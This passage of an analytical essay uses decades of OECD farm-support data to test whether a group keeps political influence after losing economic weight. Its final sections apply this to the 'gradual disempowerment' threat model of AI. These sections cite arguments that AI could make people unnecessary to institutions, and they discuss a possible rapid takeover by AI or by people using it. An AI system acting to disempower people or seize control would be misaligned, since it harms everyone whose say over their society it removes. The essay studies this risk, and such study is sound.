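| 1965-69 | 38 million | $125 billion | $3,261 |
| 1970-74 | 32 million | $112 billion | $3,491 |
| 1975-79 | 28 million | $186 billion | $6,625 |
| 1980-84 | 24 million | $223 billion | $9,151 |
| 1985-89 | 21 million | $238 billion | $11,091 |
| 1990-94 | 18 million | $235 billion | $12,857 |
| 1995-99 | 15 million | $193 billion | $12,539 |
| 2000-04 | 13 million | $173 billion | $13,447 |
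| 2005-07 | 11 million | $130 billion | $11,681 |

Between the late 1960s and the late 1980s, the number of farm workers fell by 44% while farm support rose by 90% after inflation. The workforce kept shrinking at much the same pace afterwards, by roughly 12-16% every five years, with no visible change when support began to fall.

The decline was steepest in Japan, which had about 12 million farm workers in the late 1960s, 5 million in the late 1980s and 2.5 million in 2000-04. Over the same periods, the number in Western Europe fell from about 21 million to 11 million and then 6.5 million. The United States and Canada together had about 5 million in the late 1960s and still had more than 4 million in the late 1980s, so most of their decline must have come before 1965.

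Comparable figures for farming's share of jobs and output in the main economies are available only from the mid-1980s. The first four columns of figures below come from the 1999 edition of *Agricultural policies in OECD countries*. They include forestry, and the job figures also include fishing. For the EU, farming's share of GDP covers only eight of its fifteen members at the time.

| | Share of jobs, 1986-88 | Share of jobs, 1997 | Share of GDP, 1986-88 | Share of GDP, 1996 or 1997 | %PSE, 1986-88 | %PSE, 2023-25 |
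|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 22% | 8% |
| European Union | 7.5% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 40% | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.2% | 5.3% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 64% | above 35% |
| Korea | 22.0% | 11.0% | 10.4% | 6.3% | 70% | above 40% |

Farming has since shrunk further, to about 0.8% of GDP in the United States and 1.2% in the EU, though the US share fell partly because the newer figure leaves out forestry.

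Support started to fall at different levels of farm employment in different countries. Farming provided less than 3% of American jobs when American support was near its peak. In Korea, more than a fifth of workers still farmed when support made up 70% of farmers' receipts. Korean support had also grown quickly. Anderson puts the rate of assistance at 7.4% in 1967, and the OECD's 70% of receipts is equivalent to a rate of 233% twenty years later.

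The order of events is clearer than any threshold. The table dates the largest loss of workers from 1965 onwards, and it dates assistance using the rate that excludes decoupled payments.

| | Largest loss of farm workers | Peak of assistance | First period of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | Between 1965-69 and 1970-74 | 1985-89 | 1990-94 |
| United States and Canada | Probably before 1965 | 1985-89 | 1990-94 |
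| Japan | Between 1965-69 and 1970-74 | 1985-2004, with little change | 2005-07 |

In Western Europe, assistance to farmers first fell about twenty years after farming lost workers fastest. In Japan, the gap was about thirty-five years. If any region lost workers even faster before 1965, its gap is longer. The date when assistance fell in Japan is uncertain because world food prices rose steeply in 2005-07.

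Support that rises while farming shrinks is an old pattern. According to Anderson, advanced economies have most often used farm trade barriers over the past two centuries to protect farmers under pressure to shed labour. French and German farmers won protection after cheap American grain arrived in the 1870s and 1880s. Japan put a tariff on rice in 1904, after it began to depend on imports, and by the late 1930s its domestic rice price was more than 60% above the world price. As countries grew richer, they generally moved from taxing farmers to supporting them, but not at a predictable rate. In Anderson's regression for rich countries, income per head accounts for only 14% of the variation in the relative rate of assistance.

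### Three denominators

The date at which support peaked depends on what one divides it by.

| Support divided by | What the result measures | Highest value in rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| Farm receipts | How strongly policy favours a given amount of farm output | 1985-89 |
| Farm workers | How much support there is for each person in farming | 2000-04 |
| GDP | How large a burden support places on the whole economy | 1986-88 or earlier |

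The %PSE accounts for the size of the farm sector because it measures support as a share of farm receipts. Suppose support stays at 30% of receipts while receipts shrink from 10% to 3% of GDP. Support then falls from 3% to 0.9% of GDP, although support for each tonne of wheat is as generous as before. A fall in the %PSE is therefore a loss of support beyond what the sector's shrinking alone would cause.

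Measuring support as a share of farm receipts can also hide cuts. OECD's *Evolution of agricultural support in real terms* finds that producer support in member countries fell by 20% after inflation between 1986 and 1999. Receipts also fell as world prices declined, so support as a share of receipts fell by only two percentage points, and farmers depended on it almost as much as before.

### Support per farmer

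Support per farmer can rise even as the %PSE falls. Suppose the average farmer has receipts of $50,000, of which 36% is support. Farms then grow larger and more productive, and average receipts rise to $200,000, of which 13% is support. Support per farmer has risen from $18,000 to $26,000, but if prices across the economy have doubled in the meantime, the $26,000 buys less than the $18,000 did.

Anderson's inflation-adjusted figures show that the rate of assistance, counting decoupled payments, fell from about 59% to 44% between 1985-89 and 2000-04 in the six economies or regions in the table of farm workers. Output per worker, valued at prices without support, rose from about $19,000 to $31,000. Support per worker therefore rose by 21%, from $11,091 to $13,447. Total support fell by more than a quarter, but it was spread over eight or nine million fewer workers.

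In Japan, support per worker rose from $1,301 in 1965-69 to $16,933 in 2000-04, thirteen times as much. Both the rate of assistance and output per worker increased, by factors of 2.4 and 5.4 respectively. The figures are in dollars, so the yen's rise against the dollar probably explains part of the increase in output per worker.

Low rates of support can also be valuable to farmers when farms are large. In 1965-69 the rate of assistance was 68% in Western Europe and 11% in North America. Support per worker was still similar, at $4,259 and $3,733, because an American or Canadian farm worker produced more than five times as much by value. Farmers in both places would have had about as much money at stake in keeping the policy.

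The OECD once published its own figures for support per full-time farmer. In 1996-98 these ranged from about $500 a year in Mexico to $34,000 in Switzerland. The figures include hired workers and unpaid family members as well as farmers, as does Anderson's measure in principle. Neither shows what the typical farm owner receives. Most support goes to the largest farms, so their owners may receive many times the average, while hired workers may receive nothing.

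EU producer support in 2022-24 averaged about $12,000 a year for each of the EU's 8.4 million farm workers. In the United States, it averaged about $15,000 a year for each direct agricultural job. These amounts are in current dollars, so after more than twenty years of inflation, $12,000 is worth much less than the rich-country average of $13,447 per worker in 2000-04. Support per worker in the EU has probably stopped rising, although the comparison is less exact because the EU has since admitted eastern members with many small farms.

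### Support as a share of GDP

No comparable estimate of support as a share of GDP exists for the years before 1986, but Anderson's totals give some indication. Support in rich countries grew by about 3.3% a year after inflation between 1965-69 and 1985-89. If their economies grew at a similar rate, support held steady as a share of GDP while farming lost nearly half its workers. Later the total fell in real terms while GDP kept growing, so the share must have dropped quickly.

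Total support to farming in OECD member countries fell from 2.1% of GDP in 1986-88 to 1.7% in 1991-93 and 1.3% in 1996-98, according to the OECD's *Agricultural policies in OECD countries*. The OECD's *Restoring Public Finances* puts it at 0.53% in 2024. The share of GDP devoted to farm support is therefore about a quarter of what it was in the late 1980s.

Across the 54 countries the OECD covered in 2025, support fell much less as a share of GDP, from 1.1% in 2000-02 to 0.89% in 2022-24. This is partly because emerging economies, where the share is higher, make up a growing part of the total.

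The totals for OECD countries also include food assistance, nearly all of it American. By 1996-98 this assistance was already large enough that American food policy, on balance, subsidised buyers of farm products, even though price support raised what they paid for milk and sugar. Subsidies to consumers rose from about 5% of total OECD support in 1986-88 to 21% in 2022-24. Excluding them, total support fell from about 2.0% of GDP to 0.42% between the two periods.

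Support to producers alone fell even more, from about 1.6% of GDP in 1986-88 to 0.33% in 2024, a drop of nearly four fifths. This was mainly because support fell by about two thirds as a share of farm receipts, but also because farm receipts fell by roughly a third relative to GDP.

OECD figures show that producer support fell from about 30% of farm receipts in 2004 to about 13% in 2022-24. That drop alone would have more than halved producer support relative to GDP, even if receipts had grown as fast as the economy. High farm prices have also kept receipts up in recent years. These figures do not fit well with the OECD's explanation that total support fell as a share of GDP over the past twenty years mainly because farming became a smaller part of the economy. Farming's shrinking share made support easier to afford, but it does not explain why support fell so much as a share of farm receipts.

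The cost to each consumer was modest even when support was high. For the products that Anderson's project covers, farm policies cost people in rich countries an average of $199 a year in 1985-89 and $94 in 2000-04, at 2000 prices. The average Japanese consumer paid $498 a year in 1990-94, or less than $1.50 a day.

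## Lasting influence or delayed decline

Support to farmers in rich countries rose for about thirty years and then fell for nearly forty, while farming shrank throughout. The persistence and lag readings are both consistent with this history, so choosing between them requires cases where their predictions differ.

| | Persistence reading | Lag reading |
|---|---|---|
| Support per farmer | Holds up | Falls in the end |
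| Support after world prices drop | Returns to its old level | Recovers less each time |
| Price support that governments remove | Payments of similar value replace it | Payments replace part of it or none |
| Timing across countries | Unrelated to when farming shrank | Countries where farming shrank earlier cut earlier |
| Long-run level | Settles well above zero | Heads towards zero |

### Whether support comes back

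Support per farm worker was higher in 2000-04 than in the late 1980s, which suits persistence, but it has probably stopped rising since.

World prices provide a better test because they have risen and fallen several times. Anderson, Rausser and Swinnen (2013), in *Political Economy of Public Policies*, report yearly assistance coefficients for high-income countries, counting each country equally. The coefficient fell from 1.46 in 1972 to 1.26 in 1974, when world prices soared, but reached 1.61 by 1976. When prices slumped in the mid-1980s, it climbed from 1.77 in 1984 to 2.37 in 1987. The next price spike took it from 1.41 in 2005 to 1.21 in 2008, but this time it did not rise again when prices dropped, and was 1.19 in 2009. The OECD's measure, which includes more kinds of payment, rose by two points that year, but it soon fell again and barely moved when prices declined in the mid-2010s.

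Support therefore returned in full after the price spike of the 1970s but only briefly, if at all, after those of 2008 and 2011. This favours the lag interpretation, though prices in the 2010s never returned to their 2000 level.

A rebound in measured support is also weaker evidence of farmers' influence than it seems. On average, barely half of a change in a world price reaches domestic markets within a year, so measured support rises when world prices fall, even if farmers have won no new concessions.

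Payments replaced some of the lost price support in the EU but not in the United States. *Impact of the WTO on Agricultural and Food Policies* (Swinnen, Olper and Vandemoortele, 2012) puts price support, including payments tied to output, at 92% of EU support in 1986. By 2023-25 the share was about 28%, according to FarmingUK. Because total EU support fell from 40% of receipts to 17.4%, these shares imply that price support fell from about 37% of receipts to 5%, while other support rose from 3% to nearly 13%. Payments therefore replaced roughly three tenths of what farmers lost, and rising world prices made up some of the rest. In the United States, price support fell from about 10% of receipts to half a percent, and other support also fell, from about 12% to 6 or 7%.

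### The lag as a model

In its simplest form, the lag reading makes support proportional to farming's economic weight some decades earlier:

Support in year *t* = *b* × economic weight in year (*t* − *L*)

Here *L* is the lag in years and *b* is a constant. With a lag of 30 years and a *b* of 3, a country where farming provided 10% of jobs in 1990 would have support equal to 30% of receipts in 2020.

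To estimate the lag between farm employment and farm support, a researcher would collect data on farming's share of jobs in many countries. They would then test every lag from zero to, say, 60 years and keep the one that predicts support with the smallest errors after allowing for world prices and trade. Testing a 60-year lag would require employment figures from 1926 to explain support in 1986, when the support figures begin.

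Even with such data, the estimate could fail, because farming has shrunk at a fairly steady rate. Suppose its share of jobs was 20% in 1950 and fell by 3% a year, to about 11% in 1970, 6% in 1990 and 3.2% in 2010. Support was 18% of receipts in 2010. A lag of 20 years fits if *b* is about 3, since three times the 1990 share of 6% is 18%. A lag of 40 years fits equally well if *b* is about 1.65. Both predict the same support for 2030, just under 10% of receipts.

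Lasting influence and delayed decline could be told apart only if the pace of farming's decline had changed. If it had sped up sharply in one decade, the lag would be the time until support also began to fall faster. But the farm workforce of rich countries shrank by a similar proportion every five years, so there is no clear break to measure from. The first fall in assistance came about twenty years after the largest loss of workers in Western Europe and about thirty-five years after it in Japan. Each region provides only one such gap, and other events around 1990 could explain the fall in Europe as well as a lag does.

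Comparisons between countries suggest that farm support does not fall a fixed time after farming shrinks. American farming shrank earlier than Western European farming, yet in both places assistance peaked in 1985-89 and started falling in 1990-94. In Korea, farming's share of jobs halved between 1986-88 and 1997. Anderson and colleagues show that Korean assistance to farming relative to other industries peaked in the same decade, at 180%, and averaged 148% in the next. The lag was about ten years in Korea and thirty-five in Japan.

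The simple model also fails before the peak. Support doubled as a share of receipts between the 1950s and the late 1980s, although under the model it should have fallen because farming was already shrinking.

Political economists have explained the rise without assuming a lag. In a country of 100 people, 50 of them farmers, giving each farmer $1,000 costs everyone else $1,000. With ten farmers it costs the others $111 each, and with two farmers about $20. Farmers lose votes as their numbers fall, but other people have less reason to object. Anderson and colleagues cite models by de Gorter, Nielson and Rausser (1992) and by Swinnen (1994) in which, under plausible assumptions, the weaker opposition matters more than the lost votes.

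The example suggests that this advantage runs out. As the number of farmers falls from 50 to ten, the cost to each outsider falls ninefold but the farm vote only fivefold. From ten farmers to two, both fall about fivefold, so shrinking further no longer helps. Support could then level off, or fall if other conditions became less favorable to farmers. A rise and later fall in support is therefore not enough to show that farmers' influence lags their economic weight by decades.

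Ordinary policy inertia also cannot produce a lag that long. Swinnen and colleagues estimate that 68-88% of one year's support in OECD countries carries over into the next, after allowing for income and trade. At those rates, half the effect of any disturbance disappears within about two to five years. A longer lag would have to come from something that changes more slowly, such as electoral districts or party loyalties.

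### How fast support is falling

Support in OECD countries fell from 28% of receipts in 2000-02 to 13% in 2022-24. Over the 22 years between the midpoints of these periods, the average yearly rate of decline, using natural logarithms, was:

ln(28 ÷ 13) ÷ 22 ≈ 0.035

Support thus fell by about 3.5% a year, halving roughly every 20 years. At this pace, it would reach 6.5% of receipts around 2043 and a little over 3% around 2063. The farm workforce of rich countries halved about every 23 years between the late 1960s and the early 2000s. The two rates should be similar if the lag reading is correct.

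But the decline in support slowed, from an average of 4.4% a year up to 2010-12 to 2.7% a year afterwards. Persistence would also produce a slowing decline if support were approaching a floor. If the floor is 10% of receipts, support was 18 points above it in 2000-02, 8 in 2010-12 and 3 in 2022-24, halving every eight or nine years. Three averages are too few to establish that a floor exists. The two curves will be easy to tell apart by 2043, though, when the one with a floor gives 10.6% and the one without gives 6.5%.

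For single countries, the result of the same calculation depends heavily on the measure. The table compares 1986-88 with 2022-24, using figures from *Government support for Canadian farmers has plummeted*, except that Iceland's end point is Ruíz Simón's figure for 2023-25. "Increase in receipts" is relative to receipts without support.

| | %PSE, start and end | Years to halve | Increase in receipts, start and end | Years to halve |
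|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 76% to 52% | 68 | 317% to 108% | 24 |
| Norway | 70% to 47% | 63 | 233% to 89% | 26 |
| Japan | 64% to 32% | 36 | 178% to 47% | 19 |
| European Union | 40% to 16.4% | 28 | 67% to 20% | 20 |
| Canada | 36% to 8.2% | 17 | 56% to 9% | 14 |
| United States | 22% to 7% | 22 | 28% to 8% | 19 |
| Australia | 7% to 2.7% | 26 | 8% to 3% | 25 |

Support in Iceland and Norway is hardly changing as measured by the %PSE, but the increase in receipts due to support is halving about every 25 years, not much more slowly than in the EU. The measures differ because the %PSE changes little when support is very high.

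Higher world prices alone would not have produced such similar rates of decline. If world prices rise by a quarter while domestic prices stay the same, a domestic price goes from four times the world price to 3.2 times, and the excess over the world price shrinks by about a quarter, from 300% to 220%. A domestic price 40% above the world price ends up only 12% above it, so the excess shrinks by 70%. For the proportional declines to be this close, the most protective governments must have cut support by more than rising world prices did. These countries are usually the best examples of persistent support, but they have reduced it a great deal.

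### Trade agreements, budgets and world prices

A third interpretation is that farmers' influence has not changed, and that support fell because trade agreements limited it, governments could not afford it, and world prices rose toward domestic ones. There is some evidence for this interpretation, since market forces may account for between a third and two thirds of the decline.

This reading and the lag reading both predict a fall in total support, but they predict different outcomes in particular disputes. If farmers' influence is intact, they should keep winning where no treaty or budget limit applies, and governments that cut support should compensate them. If their influence has waned, they should lose such disputes and get little compensation for cuts.

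Swinnen and colleagues used OECD figures for 28 countries, including 16 OECD members with data from 1986 to 2009, to test whether the Uruguay Round trade rules affected farm support. They compared support before and after the rules took effect in each country, allowing for income per head, net farm exports and the previous year's support. They found no sign that support had already started to change in the six years beforehand. The rules had no statistically significant effect on total support, but in the OECD countries they cut the share of price support within the total by 5-6 percentage points in the first year. Because each year's share depends on the last, that effect would eventually grow to 17-19 points.

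The authors conclude that the agreement changed the form of support but not its amount. For OECD countries, they estimate that it reduced total support by between one and three points of production value in the first year, which would build up to nine or ten points over time. These estimates are so imprecise that they are consistent with no effect, but also with an effect large enough to explain much of the decline.

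Governments also decide which trade rules to accept. Many agreed to tariff ceilings far above the tariffs they were charging, and Anderson and colleagues observe that the EU seemed willing to let the following round of talks collapse over farm policy. Farmers still have influence if a government will do that for them. Treating the agreements as outside pressure therefore overstates how much support they forced governments to take from farmers.

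The budget cost of farm support depends on trade. A country that imports food collects duty when it protects its farmers, while a country with a surplus has to pay to get rid of it abroad. Consistent with this, Swinnen and colleagues estimate that in the long run, a country whose net farm exports equal half its output has support about 13 points lower than one whose farm trade balances. Budget pressure explains recent cuts less well. The OECD finds that price support has fallen by more than budgetary support, although only budgetary support is paid directly from the budget. In its 2026 survey of government savings, almost a third of 39 respondents reported cuts affecting farming or related industries, but the amounts were modest. Austria planned to save €110 million, or about 0.02% of GDP.

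Farmers have won some recent disputes and lost others. The EU extended duty-free access for Ukrainian food in 2024 but limited imports of sugar, poultry, maize and some other products to their 2021-23 average. Poland, Hungary and Slovakia kept their own import bans in defiance of the common policy, and Poland paid its cereal farmers for losses linked to the war. These were clear victories for farmers, and no treaty required them. But Denmark introduced a tax on livestock emissions, and Australia banned the export of live sheep by sea from May 2028. Governments can evidently impose losses on farmers, but they often compensate those affected. The OECD reports that the Australian government paired its ban with money for the affected exporters. In the EU, payments to farmers for things other than crops and livestock rose by 56% in 2024, mainly because governments were buying out livestock farms.

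England is a harsher case. The government is cutting unconditional farm payments every year on a schedule fixed in law and will end them in 2027. Farmers can collect the shrinking payments even if they leave farming, and the savings go to schemes that pay for environmental work and productivity. FarmingUK reports that the main environmental scheme now caps each agreement at £100,000. Overall British support has fallen by about a third since 2017-21, although price movements explain part of this. Leaving the EU hardly changed farming's share of the British economy, but it did change who decided on the payments. British farmers seem to have owed part of their support to an EU system in which farmers elsewhere had more power.

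### Studies of farmers' influence

Other research looks at influence more directly, and Anderson and colleagues review much of it. Swinnen, Banerjee and de Gorter (2001) used long historical records to compare reforms of voting rights. They found that giving the vote to small farmers and tenants in the early twentieth century led to more protection, but reforms that gave it to both supporters and opponents of protection made no difference. A later study by Olper, Falkowski and Swinnen compared countries before and after they became democracies, and found that democracy improved the treatment of farmers but a return to autocracy did not worsen it. This fits the persistence explanation, in which support outlives the conditions that created it, although most of these transitions took place outside rich countries.

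Farmers can also rely on allies whose importance does not shrink with the farm population. Gawande and Hoekman (2006) and López (2008) found that political contributions from agribusiness and food companies affected American farm policy. If such firms keep a programme in place, its survival shows little about the power of farmers.

Some evidence suggests that farmers' influence has weakened. Olper and Swinnen argue that newspapers and television mostly inform large groups, which gives the majority a better chance of noticing policies that favour a few. This should hurt farmers in rich countries and help them in poor ones. Using the World Bank data, they found that the media had a substantial effect on food policy. Commercial television spread across Europe from the 1980s, about when support began to fall, so it is a possible cause of the fall that is unrelated to farm employment decades earlier.

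The conditions that explain the level of support explain its decline less well. In a regression on data for rich countries from 1955 to 2007, income and farmland per head together account for 42% of the variation in farm assistance relative to other industries. They account for 47% in the years before 1985 and 40% in the years after. Relative assistance is about 21 percentage points lower in a country with twice as much arable land per head. The regression does not include past farm employment, so it cannot show whether a delayed effect of that employment would account for any of the remaining variation.

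Theories of lobbying mostly predict that farm support will persist. In a growing industry, newcomers arrive to share any subsidy and compete away the gain. Few newcomers enter a shrinking industry, so the remaining producers can keep what they win and have more reason to lobby for it. Other models assume that governments dislike letting any group suffer a sudden loss, so they predict aid after a drought or a price slump.

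The disaster aid behind much of the increase since 2023 fits the second kind of model. A government may give such aid to any group in trouble, so the aid would be better evidence of farmers' influence if they got more than other businesses with similar losses, or if the money continued after the emergency. Some of the aid has already stopped. Japanese support for farm inputs fell by 48% in 2024 when temporary help with fertiliser costs ended, and Bulgaria is phasing out payments introduced because of the war in Ukraine.

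### How far each reading survives

The case for lasting influence is strongest in Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Japan and Korea. Farming is a small part of all five economies, but support still provides between a third and a half of farmers' receipts. In each country except Norway, farm policy costs buyers at least a fifth of what they spend on farm products. The OECD links the five countries' price support to self-sufficiency and, in the three European countries, to preserving traditional landscapes, so many people besides farmers may want it. Delayed decline is still possible here. If the percentage by which support raises Norwegian farmers' receipts above their unsupported level keeps halving every 26 years, support will make up about 31% of receipts in 2049. If the share is still close to 47% then, that would be strong evidence against delayed decline.

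The third reading fits the evidence best in the EU. Assistance relative to other industries fell from 77% in the 1980s to 11% in 2005-10, at a time of trade talks, costly surpluses and rising world prices. Anderson and colleagues find almost no such fall in Western European countries outside the EU, although the OECD's figures for Switzerland show a large one. EU governments compensated farmers for part of the cuts, and farmers have since won important concessions. The third reading cannot easily explain why compensation was only partial, or why support fell so quickly in Britain once its own government was in charge.

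The case for delayed decline looks strongest in the United States and Canada, where support has fallen to a low level and payments did not replace lost price support. But world prices strongly influenced the timing of the American decline, and payments are rising again now that crop prices are low. Small groups have also kept their protection. Sugar is the only American farm product that still has price support, which provides 34% of sugar growers' receipts.

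Australia and New Zealand provide little evidence for any of the readings. For most of the twentieth century, tariffs on manufactured goods hurt their farmers more than farm support helped them. Both governments then removed most of the industrial tariffs along with the farm support, and Anderson and colleagues estimate that the remaining distortion in both sectors is close to zero. Farmers there lost their subsidies but were no longer at a disadvantage to manufacturers, so the end of support does not show that they had lost influence.

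## What the farm record can say about human influence after AI

Farmers are among the few groups whose work lost most of its economic importance in countries where they could still vote. Some researchers expect AI to do the same to everyone's work, and fear that people will then have little say over their societies. How relevant farmers' experience is to this fear depends on why work is thought to give people influence.

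### The gradual disempowerment argument

Many warnings about AI describe a sudden loss of control to a system that outwits people or turns against them. Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues with several co-authors that people could lose control without any such event, because companies, governments and audiences would all have ordinary reasons to replace people with AI. The argument has four steps:

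1. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they could not function without people. A government that lives on taxes from wages has to keep its workers healthy and reasonably content.
2. AI will eventually do almost everything that people do for these institutions, and do it better or more cheaply.
3. Institutions will then have little reason to serve people, and those that keep people involved will lose out to competitors that do not.
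4. Losses in one area will make it harder to defend the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion.

The paper concludes that the loss of human influence would be global and permanent. It argues that this could even end in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources. Building AI systems that do what their designers want would not be enough to prevent it, because competition would push the designers to leave people out.

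David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author, put the argument more bluntly in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries, he said, because "they've needed us". Even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He also cited an account of why Prussia began to educate its people in the 1700s. Armies of musketeers were beating knights and poorly armed peasants, and musketeers needed some schooling. Elites disliked the change, but military competition left them little choice. If competition once forced states to empower ordinary people, it could also force states to disempower them when they are no longer useful.

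Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument from oil and minerals. Governments funded by natural resources often neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing citizens' work. AI could put every government in that position. Drago and Laine deny that this is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive and to spread control of it widely, and they want institutions to become more democratic. Oil wealth has not had the same result everywhere. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia, where people with comfortable state-funded jobs risk losing them if they make trouble, with Norway, where a strong democratic government has shared out the oil wealth.

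The United States is still far from living on AI income alone, since employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of its gross domestic income.

### The objection from farming

Critics of the claim that people will lose their influence once AI takes over their work could point to farmers. Farmers in rich countries lost most of their economic weight, but governments went on transferring large sums to them for decades. If farmers could keep their influence without much economic weight, people in general might too.

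The farm record supports this objection unevenly.

| Claim about people and AI | What happened to farmers |
|---|---|
| Governments serve people because they need their work | Support was highest in some of the countries where imports could most cheaply have replaced local farmers |
| The need for people's work disappears | Farming's share of jobs and output fell, but people still had to eat |
| People's influence then erodes | Support rose for about thirty years while farming shrank, then fell for nearly forty |
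| Losses in one area spread to others | Farmers used their political strength to make up for economic losses, and kept their votes when support fell |

The objection is most persuasive on the first claim. Swiss farm prices were nearly five times world prices in the late 1980s, so Swiss shoppers had more to gain than almost anyone from replacing their farmers' produce with imports. A government that helped only the people it needed would have done little for these farmers, yet they were among the most heavily supported in the OECD. The usual reply is that the government did need them as insurance, because imports can fail in a war or a trade dispute. That probably explains some of the support, but it is harder to believe that it explains all of it, or why this insurance should have cost so much more in Switzerland than in the United States.

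The force of the objection depends on how one reads the later decline. Under the persistence reading, farmers have kept their influence without economic weight and need not lose it, which would refute the claim that influence always follows economic weight. Kulveit's argument can survive with the weaker claim that influence usually erodes when competition is strong enough, which a single group cannot refute. Farmers are also a case that critics would pick because their support lasted, and nobody publishes yearly support estimates for trades that lost their work and their influence together.

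If support instead fell because of trade agreements, budgets and world prices, farmers' influence may be intact, and the objection is about as strong as it would be if support had persisted. But Kulveit could reply that outside pressure is also how people are supposed to lose out to AI. Competition can make protecting a group too expensive even for a government that sincerely wants to do it.

If farmers' influence is falling with their economic weight, but after a lag, their example shows only that the fall can take decades. The objection then becomes an estimate of how long people might keep their influence after AI, rather than a reason to expect that they will keep it.

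### What a delay would be worth

In Western Europe, farm support began to fall about twenty years after the period when farms lost workers fastest. A similar delay could be very valuable to people facing AI, or nearly worthless, depending on what determines its length.

If the delay comes from things that change as years pass, such as politicians' careers or a generation's party loyalties, it should last about as long however fast AI improves. If it depends on how quickly the group loses its economic role, faster automation would shorten it. The table compares the delays in three places with the time farm employment took to halve. The halving times are based on the number of farm workers between the late 1960s and late 1980s, except Korea's, which is based on farming's share of jobs between 1986-88 and 1997.

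| | Time for farm employment to halve | Delay before support fell | Delay, in halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 21 years | about 20 years | 0.9 |
| Japan | 16 years | about 35 years | 2.2 |
| Korea | 10 years | about 10 years | 1.0 |

Suppose AI halves the share of work done by people every four years. If the delay lasts between 0.9 and 2.2 halvings, people would have roughly four to nine years before their influence began to fall, rather than ten to thirty-five. This calculation assumes that the delay is shorter when employment falls faster. Korea fits that assumption, with the fastest decline in employment and the shortest delay. Japan does not, because its farm workforce shrank faster than Western Europe's and support still lasted much longer. Three uncertain delays are too little evidence to settle this, but they are a reason not to assume that people would have decades.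 Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only compared with the standard scenario of a sudden takeover.

A short delay could still be enough if people used it well. Duvenaud describes a race in which human influence declines while the ability to coordinate improves, partly because AI can forecast a policy's results and help rivals make agreements they can trust. People would want to reach those agreements while they still had a say in them.

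American farm families seem to have come through the decline in support fairly well. The New Republic's *Why Won't Farmers Rebel Against Trumponomics?* reports that their median income has been above the national median every year since 1988, although the farms often run at a loss. The families' wealth comes from land and other capital, and some have jobs off the farm. Once AI can do every job, they would have only their wealth to fall back on.

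A delay also makes the problem harder to notice. Tom Davidson, who has studied how small groups could use AI to seize power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. He reasons that people will understand a slow process much better once it is under way, and will have powerful AI to help them respond. But farm support would have been a poor early warning. It peaked in the late 1980s, after the farm workforce had shrunk by nearly half in twenty years. Anyone who judged farmers' position by this support would have seen it improve for most of that period.

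The early effects of AI could be just as reassuring. Duvenaud expects services to become cheaper and better for the average person at first, and compares people to a turkey that takes each day's feeding as evidence of the farmer's good intentions. Some of Duvenaud's co-authors are trying to build an index of gradual disempowerment, but it is hard to know what to measure. A politician who relies on AI advice may be serving voters better or losing control of the decisions. Even the share of GDP that goes to humans could be misleading if human-machine hybrids won the legal right to count as human.

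Duvenaud thinks the most likely outcome is some gradual disempowerment followed by a rapid takeover, by AI or by people using it. A coup today needs the cooperation of many soldiers, while one carried out with a robot army might need only the few people who control it. Twenty more years of generous payments would do little to protect people from such a takeover.

### How farmers differ from humanity as a whole

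Farmers have lost economic weight, meaning their share of jobs and output, but their work is still necessary. Although American farms produce only about 0.8% of GDP, the country would lose far more than 0.8% of its output if they all stopped producing. Farming became a small part of the economy largely because it took fewer people to grow enough food, and demand for food is limited. Kulveit's argument is about whether institutions can do without people. AI would reduce people's share of the economy and also make their work unnecessary, and the farm record doesn't show how governments treat a group once its work is no longer needed.

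The people who left farming also remained useful to the state. They moved to factories and offices, where they paid taxes and could go on strike, and many still had parents or siblings on a farm. Farmers therefore lived among people whose work the government needed. They could count on their rights to vote and go to court partly because everyone else relied on those rights too. Farmers risked losing only a subsidy, but if Kulveit is right, AI would weaken the rights themselves.

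Farmers could also rely on other people to pay for their support. In the earlier example of a country with 100 people, giving $1,000 each to two farmers cost everyone else about $20 each, which was too little for most of them to fight over. If all 100 people depend on transfers, no large group of human taxpayers is left to pay for them. The money has to come from whoever owns or controls the AI systems, and these people may be few, rich and well organised. A campaign to tax AI companies would therefore face opponents with a strong reason to organise, which the opponents of farm lobbies mostly lacked.

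On the other hand, people as a whole have all the votes. Those who lose their jobs to AI would be a majority, whereas farmers had to persuade or trade favours with a majority that did not farm. As long as elections decide who governs, being a majority is a much stronger position than farmers have had for generations.

Duvenaud doubts that it would last. If nobody can earn a living by working, a group can get richer only by persuading the government to give it a larger share of the available money. Politics would become more bitter, and people with no jobs would have plenty of time for it. Governments might respond by restricting protest, which they would also have less reason to fear. Duvenaud gives the example of the Canadian truckers who drove to the capital during the pandemic and blocked its streets for weeks. People who no longer drive for a living could not do this, as farmers can with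 tractors.

Transfers to everyone might at least be affordable. Suppose the 100 people each produce $50,000 a year, for a total output of $5 million. AI then takes over all the work and output grows to $50 million. Replacing everyone's lost income would take 10% of output. Producer support in OECD countries was about 0.33% of GDP in 2024. For payments to everyone to take that small a share, output would have to grow about 300-fold from the original $5 million. Duvenaud imagines an economy hundreds or thousands of times its present size. If it grows that much, supporting everyone might take no larger a share of output than supporting farmers does in OECD countries today.

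The danger in this case comes later, when a shortage of something like land or energy limits growth. An acre that houses one family might by then power millions of digital minds, and other users of the land could see the family as wasteful. Landowners might do well for a time. Drago and Laine cite the researcher Matthew Barnett's point that the share of output going to inputs in fixed supply, such as land, can grow as everything else becomes plentiful. Farmers who own their land could therefore be better placed than most people, for reasons unrelated to farm policy.

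Competition between states could also limit what governments spend on their citizens. At a conference that Duvenaud helped to organise, one speaker argued that arms races take money from welfare. Another participant replied with a model in which two rival powers can settle into a stable pattern and still spend heavily on welfare. Farm support is a small precedent for rivalry benefiting people, since Western Europe and North America spent more on their farmers in the 1980s partly to compete for export markets. But they were competing to sell what the farmers grew, and states would have no such reason to compete in supporting people who produce nothing.

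### Whether owning capital is enough

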